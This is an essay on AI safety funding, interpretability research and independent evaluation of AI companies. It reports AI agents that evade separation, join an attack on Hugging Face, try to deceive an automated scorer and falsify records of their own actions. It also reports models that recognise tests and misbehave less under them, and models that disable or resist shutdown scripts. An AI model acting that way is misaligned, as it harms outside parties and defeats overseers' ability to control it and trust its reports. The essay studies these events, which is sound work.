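The earliest figures for the field were very small. Leech quotes 80,000 Hours' 2017 estimate that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe, and Seb Farquhar's 2018 total of $9.09 million for the field. For 2020, Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a technical discussion site, since late 2018. To his knowledge, only 37 of them worked on the subject full-time. Another list had 778 names, but many were inactive or worked on other risks. Estimates of the field's size therefore differed by a factor of about 20, depending on who was counted.

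The funder bulletin's estimates of $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026 are about 60 and 200 times Farquhar's total. The definitions differ, but if we take the figures at face value and assume logarithmic returns, a dollar given to AI safety in general now does about 0.5% as much good as it would have done in 2018. Anyone who still uses the old figures to argue that AI safety is neglected is therefore greatly overstating the case, and would need to show that a particular part of the field is still neglected.

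Michael Dickens looked for such parts in a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, which lists 77 organisations. He concluded that technical safety research was considerably better funded than policy work, and that within policy, research was better funded than advocacy, which tries to get governments to adopt particular rules. He cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. According to Rethink Priorities' summary of the review, efforts to get safety measures adopted receive less than a tenth of the money that research does.

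Dickens says that he made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into each area, and that he spent only three months on the review. He also favours a moratorium on frontier AI, so it isn't surprising that he found advocacy lacking. But a ratio of ten to one leaves plenty of room for error. Research and adoption are also clearly complements, since a good rule protects nobody unless a government adopts it. Suppose research has a 50% chance of producing a good rule, and there is a 5% chance that a government would then adopt it. Adding five percentage points to the chance of adoption would double the chance of success from 2.5% to 5%, while adding them to the chance of producing a good rule would raise it only to 2.75%.

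This doesn't mean that a group of mathematicians should start lobbying. They might be poor at it, and Dickens acknowledges that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default. He says he doesn't recommend technical projects partly because other people know that area better, and partly because several funders, including the UK AI Security Institute and Open Philanthropy, had recently invited proposals for neglected technical research. Gaps that funders have publicly listed may soon be filled.

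He was less careful about tractability when he turned to animals. He suggests an 80% chance that an AI aligned with human values would also be good for animals, leaving a 20% chance that it would not. Since work on AI and animals receives much less than 20% as much money as AI safety, he infers that it does more good per dollar. According to Rethink Priorities' summary, the figure is below 5%, which would make this work at least four times as cost-effective. But that holds only if a given percentage increase in funding solves the same fraction of each problem, and if a bad outcome for animals is as important as a failure of AI safety in general.

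### The three gaps by 2026

Events since 2024 offer a partial test of whether company incentives predict which research will be neglected. Delaney and colleagues expected little change in companies' incentives to study model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and thought progress might be slow without outside money.

They were least successful with model organisms. OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up the work on emergent misalignment. In 2026, Anthropic also published an unflattering experiment on whether its own training environments had contributed to its models' break-ins, which is the kind of evidence that was expected to make companies nervous about regulators and courts.

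The incidents probably changed companies' incentives. A company that has admitted that its models attacked other people's computers has less to lose by explaining why, and it badly needs to know. Delaney and colleagues had partly anticipated this, saying that Anthropic, which pioneered the method, might continue against its apparent interests. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post had also questioned their reasoning about regulation. If researchers try hard to produce a dangerous model and can't, that is evidence that alignment is easier than people feared, so a company that expects this result has a reason to look for it.

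Specialists can still build model organisms that companies have no urgent use for. Stastny's experiments on making a misaligned model less harmful are an example, because a company would rather have an aligned model.

The forecast for multi-agent safety proved more accurate. The break-in at Hugging Face was a multi-agent failure, and OpenAI's leaders had underestimated earlier signs that its agents were communicating. Both suggest the subject was still getting too little attention two years after the study.

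All these agents belonged to OpenAI, however, so it was clear who was responsible. Delaney and colleagues were writing about accidents that several developers cause together. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs interacted unpredictably and the stock market briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value. They also cite signs that simple pricing programs have colluded over fuel prices. OpenAI now has a strong reason to stop its own agents from conspiring, but not much more reason than before to study how they interact with Google's.

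Specialist organisations are unusually well suited to testing how different companies' AI systems interact. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may hesitate to test their systems together because they fear breaking competition law or revealing trade secrets. An organisation that sells no models could run several companies' public models together and publish the results. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit, already supports such research, and the Center on Long-Term Risk works on bargaining between AIs. In 2024, the foundation's board included Dario Amodei and DeepMind's Allan Dafoe, so senior people at the companies were aware of the problem even if their employers published little about it.

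As predicted, companies left safety by design to others, and the leading ones still build their models with deep learning. But research that companies neglect may be under way elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues note that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was putting £59 million into AI systems with formal safety guarantees. That is about four times the Alignment Project's initial funding.

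The problem is still hard despite the state's funding, because proving that a system is safe requires a mathematical definition of "safe". A researcher who commented on Leech's post noted that nobody can write such a definition even for recognising kittens, let alone for not manipulating people. A small organisation could add little to the state's £59 million by hiring a few more people to prove theorems, but it might contribute a great deal if it could define even one such property well.

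Delaney and colleagues left control off their list and expected companies to move towards it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have since done. After the summer's incidents, both companies added monitoring and blocking, which limit what a model can do whether or not it is aligned. The forecast depended on outside researchers showing that the approach was promising, but the break-ins probably did more to persuade the companies than any paper.

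Even so, the outside research may have been well timed. A company that suddenly needs a safeguard can act much faster if somebody has already worked out how to design and test one. A specialist who works on something companies will never want has to do all of it alone. If companies are likely to want the work later, the specialist gains only a head start, but it may cover the months when a company needs the work most.

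## Interpretability after the companies moved in

Mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of neural networks, grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Many of the newcomers work for companies that have better access to models and more computing power than a nonprofit, and pay higher salaries. A specialist organisation that started early had to decide whether its reasons for choosing the field still held.

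### How the field filled up

AI companies have always done some of the research on interpretability. Christopher Olah, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, did much of the early work at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. By late 2022, at least five organisations were working on it: Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, the start-up Conjecture and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

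Universities and smaller groups also joined the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a long review of its unsolved problems. Six of the paper's first nine authors were at Apollo Research, a specialist organisation best known for testing whether models deceive people, and the other three were at Anthropic. Their co-authors include people from DeepMind, Harvard and MIT.

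Companies have several reasons to pay for this work. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has written that finding out what models are thinking seems "a task of overriding importance". He also hopes interpretability will reveal what models have learned about biology from DNA and protein data, which customers might pay for. Investors seem to see commercial value in it too. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, announced $50 million in funding in April 2025 and later raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It names the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft among its partners. The second round alone equals more than a quarter of the funder bulletin's estimate for all AI safety grants in 2025, although Goodfire will presumably spend some of it on products.

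If "a handful" means 10 people and "hundreds" means 300, logarithmic returns imply that one more researcher now adds a thirtieth as much as at the start, provided the work is no easier. It probably is easier, because researchers have better tools and models now do things worth explaining, such as recognising that someone is testing them. The fall in marginal value may therefore be much smaller than thirtyfold, but only a large improvement in tractability would cancel it.

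### What Anthropic found inside Claude

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) shows what a company can do with its own model. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to read the concepts a model is using but hasn't put into words.

A language model processes text in layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns this list into a score for each token that could come next. A person can't tell what the lists in the middle layers represent just by looking at the numbers.

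Gurnee and colleagues' tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a middle layer would affect what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

where h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the list after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. They average over positions and over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a list from the middle of the model by J_ℓ, then applying the model's usual final calculation, gives a ranking of the words that the list disposes the model to say.

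Averaging across prompts separates a direction's general effect from effects specific to one context. Suppose a change in one direction raises the score for "Paris" by 3 in one prompt and lowers it by 3 in another. The average is zero, so the lens does not link that direction to "Paris". If a change raises the score by about 2 in nearly every prompt, the lens links that direction to "Paris", even in a text where the model never mentions the city.

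Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It answered with only the count, but the lens showed words such as "thoughts", "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers. They use the term "J-space" for the internal states that combine a few such words, and compare it to a global workspace. In one theory of the brain, a global workspace is a small selection of information that many mental processes can use at once. In an example from Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but struggled with complex reasoning.

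The lens was also useful for safety tests. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the J-space during a test, and removing them could make the model behave maliciously when it hadn't before. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted. Removing the related words from its J-space largely undid the improvement, which is good evidence that the J-space affects behaviour.

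Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that a single token can express, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

Much of this work would be possible outside Anthropic on a different model:

| Step | What it requires | Possible outside Anthropic? |
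|---|---|---|
| Computing the lens | A model's weights and about 1,000 prompts | Yes, on any model with public weights |
| Reading Sonnet 4.5's J-space | Sonnet 4.5's weights | No |
| Comparing a model before and after its training as an assistant | Both sets of weights | Only where a developer has released both |
| Removing words from the J-space during a safety test | The ability to change a model's internal activity as it runs | Yes, on a model with public weights |
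| Training a model to reflect on its principles | Weights, computing power and engineers | Yes, on a smaller open model |

Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and the website Neuronpedia has readings from other open models. Anthropic's access was therefore essential to learn these things about Claude, but not to use the method. It may still have helped with the discovery, because a weaker model might not have had such a clear J-space.

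Outsiders also contributed without running the model. Anthropic published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* alongside the paper. Two commentators, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, had helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June. Anthropic was still revising the paper then, partly in response to their questions. Their comparative advantage was their knowledge of the theory, which helped them ask good questions.

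### Why DeepMind changed direction

Even a company team with this kind of access can choose the wrong research. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now looks for problems that matter for AGI safety and suit its skills, and tries the simplest methods first. It checks its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that resemble the ones it expects in future models.

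One reason was the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features, in the hope that people will recognise a concept in each feature. The team spent much of 2024 on them. It measured how closely the rewritten activity matched the original, but could not tell how small the error had to be for the method to be useful.

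The team learned much more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that a classifier using sparse autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data than one using the model's raw activity, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget things. They were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it knows facts about. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

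Its main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The method that worked best found the direction from only one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. DeepMind's team acknowledges that subtracting the direction might have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, but doesn't think this happened.

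In another case the team explained a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning, without needing to look inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its reasoning showed that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When the prompt said clearly that the shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. Another organisation, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction. DeepMind's team couldn't investigate, because even one of the best-equipped teams in the field has no inside access to its competitors' closed models.

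The team says it chooses projects by comparative advantage, and lists skills such as working with a model's internals, investigating one behaviour in depth and testing hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer. Nanda (2025) made a similar case in a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team uses the term more loosely than Ricardo did, because its list covers what interpretability researchers do well but not what they would give up by doing it. Someone who is excellent at investigating models might do even more good by training new researchers.

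It also doesn't settle what an outside group should do. Google DeepMind's team mostly left its access to frontier models and training data out of its advice, and believes the approach also works outside companies. Simple methods need less computing power. But the team distrusts studies of toy models and very small language models unless the studies have an especially convincing link to safety, and those are the models a small group can most easily afford. It attributes part of the success of Lindsey's five-person team to being among the first to examine new frontier models and to having private training records. The first people to examine a model can also explore for longer without a clear goal, since they are likely to find something.

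The pragmatic approach may become crowded too. The DeepMind team called it the most neglected and tractable part of interpretability, and other readers of that advice have presumably also thought of working on it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on it that year. Five more would add between 8% and 17%, which is still a useful increase.

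### Whether careful choices prevent discoveries

Some researchers objected to choosing work in this way. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote that reasoning about impact and comparative advantage steers people away from important science. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would probably have done worse if they had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk from AI without anybody fully understanding intelligence.

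*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues more specifically that the new approach makes methods for studying a model's internals compete with methods that study only its outputs and need far fewer resources. Researchers then continue with whatever performs best on the chosen task, even if other work would have produced more understanding.

DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the biggest discoveries. It wants some of the field to do this research, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. The disagreement is partly about how often exploratory projects lead to major discoveries, which nobody knows. If one project in 50 leads to a discovery worth 100 ordinary results, an exploratory project is worth two ordinary results on average. If only one in 200 does, it is worth half a result. Nobody can estimate the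 rate from past breakthroughs without also counting the projects that failed.

Companies can already pursue both kinds of research, which matters for a specialist organisation deciding what to work on. Although DeepMind has changed direction, OpenAI's interpretability researchers have kept working on the more ambitious kind, so companies have not left it to outsiders.

### Redwood's and Apollo's choices

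Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability because it found the work disappointing. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe two results from around 2022 that changed their minds.

The first came from causal scrubbing, a method Redwood developed for scoring explanations of a model's behaviour. It replaces part of the model's internal activity with activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this shouldn't matter, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. Redwood applied it to explanations proposed by various researchers, and the scores were unimpressive, even for some explanations that Redwood had thought were good.

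The second came from Ryan Greenblatt's attempt to explain how very small models, with two to four layers, decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He chose this behaviour because it had a relatively large effect on how well the models predicted text, whereas most researchers chose behaviour they expected to be easy to explain. He found many overlapping rules of thumb, some of which corrected others, and no simple way to write them down. He concluded that researchers often find one mechanism and mistake it for the whole explanation, without checking how much of the behaviour it accounts for. He warns that some of this may not apply to larger models.

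Buck Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should basically not have done interpretability. He would rather have spent the time working out how quickly AI might advance and what a realistic safety plan would look like, which he thinks would have led Redwood to its later work sooner. Much of that later work was on control, which had far fewer company papers than interpretability in the 2024 count. But Redwood's stated reasons concern tractability and usefulness, and would have applied even if no company had worked on interpretability.

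In its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo Research noted with concern that most interpretability research followed the same directions as the companies' own. It wanted to improve interpretability methods and look for their flaws from outside the companies. It was also working on its own method, because sparse autoencoders find features in a model's activity but don't directly explain how the model's weights produce them. Apollo was trying to split the weights themselves into a small set of simple parts, each with an identifiable job.

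This was a reasonable plan for a specialist, but it needed money. Apollo Research was looking for long-term commitments of at least a million dollars a year. Its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising, and it wanted to pay more competitive salaries. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance but none for interpretability, and doesn't explain the change.

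Lee Sharkey, who had led Apollo's interpretability work, moved to Goodfire. According to *Lee Sharkey*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, his team at Goodfire has worked on methods for splitting up a model's weights. Bilal Chughtai, another Apollo author of the review, co-wrote DeepMind's account of its new approach. Research that seemed to depend on a specialist organisation continued at Goodfire, a start-up with far more money. Apollo gave the research a head start if Goodfire would have taken it up anyway, but contributed much more if investors became interested only because Apollo had shown that the method was promising.

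### When an outsider should stay

Most small organisations have a good case for leaving interpretability. Five people add less than 2% to a field of 300, and a company team is likely to do the most obvious next study sooner and on a better model. A researcher who can design a careful experiment on a model's internals can probably also design one on how AI systems from different companies interact, a topic with much less competition.

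There are exceptions, and replication is probably the best of them. Anthropic has a strong interest in knowing whether the Jacobian lens works on Claude, but less interest in whether it works on every other developer's model. Suppose a finding has a 70% chance of holding for language models in general, and a replication on an open model would succeed 90% of the time if it does and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A successful replication would raise the probability to about 91%, and a failed one would lower it to about 23%. That is a large change for a project that might take a few people a few months, since somebody else has already done most of the work.

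Redwood did similar work when it scored other people's explanations of how models work. The scoring showed that some of these explanations were worse than they looked, though it produced no new ones. Redwood considers this finding one of the most important things it learned from interpretability.

If the lens fails in a replication on an open model, Anthropic can reply that Claude is different, and nobody outside the company can check. Outsiders can reduce this problem by testing several open models of different sizes. If the effect becomes stronger as models become more capable, it is more likely to exist in Claude as well. If it appears in some model families but not in others of similar ability, it may depend on how a developer trains its models, which would be worth knowing before anyone relied on the lens in a safety test.

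Specialists can also experiment on open models without a company's permission. They could train a model to have a hidden aim, especially one that no single word expresses, and see whether the lens reveals it. Gurnee and colleagues ran tests of this general kind on two models with deliberately bad behaviour, and found words such as "secretly" and "trick" in one of them. A group that tried hard to find cases where the lens fails would give developers a better idea of how far to trust it. Apollo proposed something similar in 2024.

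Methods that companies have no reason to pursue are harder to find. Splitting up a model's weights looked like one until Goodfire hired the person leading the work. Shlegeris and Greenblatt suggest experiments that are almost too small to interest a large team. One is to train a model on a single example, ask it questions and see which answers change. Another is to test whether people can learn to predict which of two features of a text a model will pick up on more strongly. Shlegeris says such experiments take curiosity more than engineering skill, though he expects it will be hard to turn many small observations into something other people want to read. Greenblatt also thinks researchers have neglected how models make decisions in pursuit of goals. He believes they could study this without explaining every layer in detail, just as biologists can study how crows decide without understanding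 each neuron.

An organisation that stays in interpretability to replicate company results can justify its work only by the value of finding out which published results are wrong, not by the importance of interpretability as a whole. That value depends on whether developers would change a safety test or a release decision after a failed replication. Before it starts, the organisation should ask the people who use the method which result would change their minds.

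## Independent testing and investigation of AI companies

Outsiders can repeat published experiments on open models without anyone's permission, but only the AI companies can see some of what people want to know, such as whether an unreleased model is dangerous or why a company's agents attacked somebody else's servers. The companies have the staff and data to find out, but they also have reasons to prefer some answers to others. An independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a company's models or investigates its incidents, can therefore do more good than the company even if it is less skilled at the work.

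Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious flaw. The company's own testers would find it 90% of the time, but the company would publish the finding only half the time. A flawed model would therefore get a clean report 55% of the time, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report would still be about 19%. A clean report from an outsider who would find the flaw only 60% of the time, but would always publish it, lowers the chance to about 15%. If the company can suppress a third of the outsider's bad findings, the chance after a clean report is about 20%, so the outsider's report is no more reassuring than the company's.

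### From ARC Evals to METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave and became a separate nonprofit that December. The Center kept its theoretical research.

METR's first tests for companies were informal. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR said it had no formal arrangements or promises of access, though it thought outside evaluators should have both. Its top priority was the science of evaluation, and it offered to help governments and other auditors use the tests it designed. It would do more auditing itself if companies gave it enough access and it could hire people without neglecting its research. This is a sensible use of comparative advantage, because many auditors can use one good test, and a group that is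 unusually good at designing tests gives up a lot by running them instead.

METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with a company on 19 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

METR has also widened what it assesses. In January 2025 it argued that models can be dangerous before their release, because companies use them internally. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies periodically instead of one model at a time. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's first attempt, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

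METR has criticised companies even while cooperating with them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating its own research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the sample size and question wording made the survey weak evidence. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access to its data. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the fear that a single bad review ends the relationship.

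### Whether there should be more evaluators

Apollo Research started without a parent organisation. Soon after starting it, Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023) that more safety organisations were needed because existing ones were turning away far too many good applicants. He guessed that there were twice as many people who could contribute within a month as there were places, and 20 times as many if one included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method for this estimate and that, as a founder, he was biased.

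Hobbhahn thought that funders would lose little even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because most of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and some might have joined teams that make models more capable. Critics answered that the field lacked good research plans and experienced mentors, not organisations. He replied that a new group could spend its first year replicating other people's work, and that people learn to lead research by trying. Others said that a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work. Hobbhahn answered that nobody can identify them in advance, and that the same argument would justify a field of any size.

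Hobbhahn suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, or at most $1.5 million per group. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR's share would have paid for 11 of Hobbhahn's groups at the highest rate.

Funding eleven small groups might well be better for theory or interpretability, where each can try a different idea. It is less suitable for testing unreleased models, because a company has to trust each group with its secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had later probed its systems. It believes that they reached no sensitive information. A group of five would have to defend itself against the same attackers with a much smaller budget.

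Having more evaluators also doesn't guarantee more independence. If METR were the only evaluator, a company that stopped working with it would have nobody else to vouch for its models, but a company that can choose among five evaluators can pick the most lenient. Hobbhahn's proposal would therefore do more for independence if somebody else chose each company's evaluator.

The UK AI Security Institute could in principle make such decisions, because it is part of a government. Taxpayers pay for it, so it doesn't have to please donors or customers. But ministers can change its priorities, and they may also want AI companies to invest in Britain. For now, like METR, it depends on companies cooperating voluntarily. The institute is also one of METR's partners and funders.

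Evaluators could also be businesses. Hobbhahn expected a large market for products that help people understand their models, and noted that venture capitalists far outnumber donors. But he warned that investors eventually need a product to sell. An evaluator's most likely customers are the companies it evaluates, and a customer who dislikes a report can buy the next one elsewhere. Epoch AI has a milder form of this conflict. According to *Support us*, it gets most of its money from grants and donations, but also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google. Such contracts are easier to defend for a group that mostly studies trends across the industry than for one that has to decide whether a particular customer was negligent.

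### Donors, free credits and AI fortunes

METR is funded by donations. *About METR* states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from the employees of frontier companies or at their direction. Its policy used to be less strict, as METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She also acknowledged there that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

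METR still accepts free use of companies' models for its evaluations, research and engineering. If a company withdrew this, a donor could pay for METR to use the models that are on sale, but no donor could buy access to unreleased ones. METR therefore depends on the companies much more for access than for money.

Redwood Research, which works with METR on some investigations, gets most of its money from a different source. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes that funding for independent scrutiny will increasingly depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny.

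A ban on gifts from current employees would not remove this conflict. Suppose a former employee gives $10 million to an evaluator and still holds $90 million in the company's shares. If the evaluator's report lowers the share price by a tenth, the donor loses $9 million. This matters even if the donor never pressures the evaluator, because the donor can support another cause next year. An evaluator could reduce the problem by asking large donors to disclose such holdings, or by limiting how much of its budget comes from people who have them.

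### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the hardest test so far for outside investigators. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine how its agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them as a contractor. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.

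For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. METR says it took no payment from OpenAI, though the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

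They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the main message board during the attack quickly took part, and their written reasoning showed that they knew it was outside their task. Some agents also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

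OpenAI had initially reported that its agents were looking for the answers to their test, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that most of them were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Hiding the answers better would therefore have left these agents with the same reason to attack.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood, lists what this left out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators could not examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had gone on since May, or their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

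They also could not run the unreleased model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too. They could read what the model had written, but could not change one condition and see whether it still attacked. This made it much harder to find out why the attack happened.

The amount of material was another obstacle. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI systems, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which was responsible for about 5% of the activity in the incident. In one case, the AI analysing a transcript failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators found no sign that this was deliberate, but readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong asked why they hadn't used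 another company's model.

One of those readers thought nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove passages and refuse to invite the same people again. The reader wanted investigators with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the team come back twice for more data.

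Wijk and colleagues also worried that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders. They write that this influenced some of their decisions while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. The reader probably went too far, since the report contains a good deal that OpenAI must have disliked. The report is strong evidence about what the agents did, but hardly any evidence about whether OpenAI had been careful enough, because the investigators had agreed not to look into that.

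### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR stated at the top of the August report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text noted it. Such a statement takes little effort and makes suppression much less useful to a company. In the example at the start of this section, the reader was misled because a report with a missing finding looked clean. If the evaluator can say that something important is missing, the reader knows not to treat the report as clean.

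METR needed this right even more in its next large investigation, a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

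An outsider working only from public models would probably have found less. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was 1.9 because it included unreleased Anthropic models. METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

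But Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

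His safety argument is good, but readers can't tell how much of the secrecy it explains, because Anthropic's commercial interest would lead to the same redactions. If Anthropic showed the same evidence to a second evaluator under the same promise of secrecy, that evaluator could say whether it agreed with METR without publishing any details.

| Investigation | Outside staff and time | What the company provided | What the company removed |
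|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' attack on Hugging Face (August 2026) | Three people, six days at OpenAI | Agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts | Nothing important, except where the report notes it |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents (October 2026) | Two people, three weeks | Its internal monitoring system | Some findings |
| Speed of Anthropic's progress (November 2026) | METR researchers, about 11 weeks | Internal data, results for unreleased models, interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most useful |

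Anthropic may have had a commercial reason to publish the main result. It was about to sell shares to the public, and the news that its models were improving twice as fast may have pleased investors, even if it alarmed safety researchers. The criticism of its risk report is therefore better evidence that METR can publish things Anthropic would rather not hear.

METR can measure a company's progress but can't decide how the company responds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against that policy.

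### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also needs employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff looked at their phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to the researcher to disappear. OpenAI also says it still supports outside evaluation and agrees with the recommendations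 the three made after they left, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The researchers call this explanation a pretext and say that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. In a post included in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies ever sharing its intellectual property. All three had warned inside the company about new model designs that might be harder to understand and control. Korbak believes that he was really dismissed for warning about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning.

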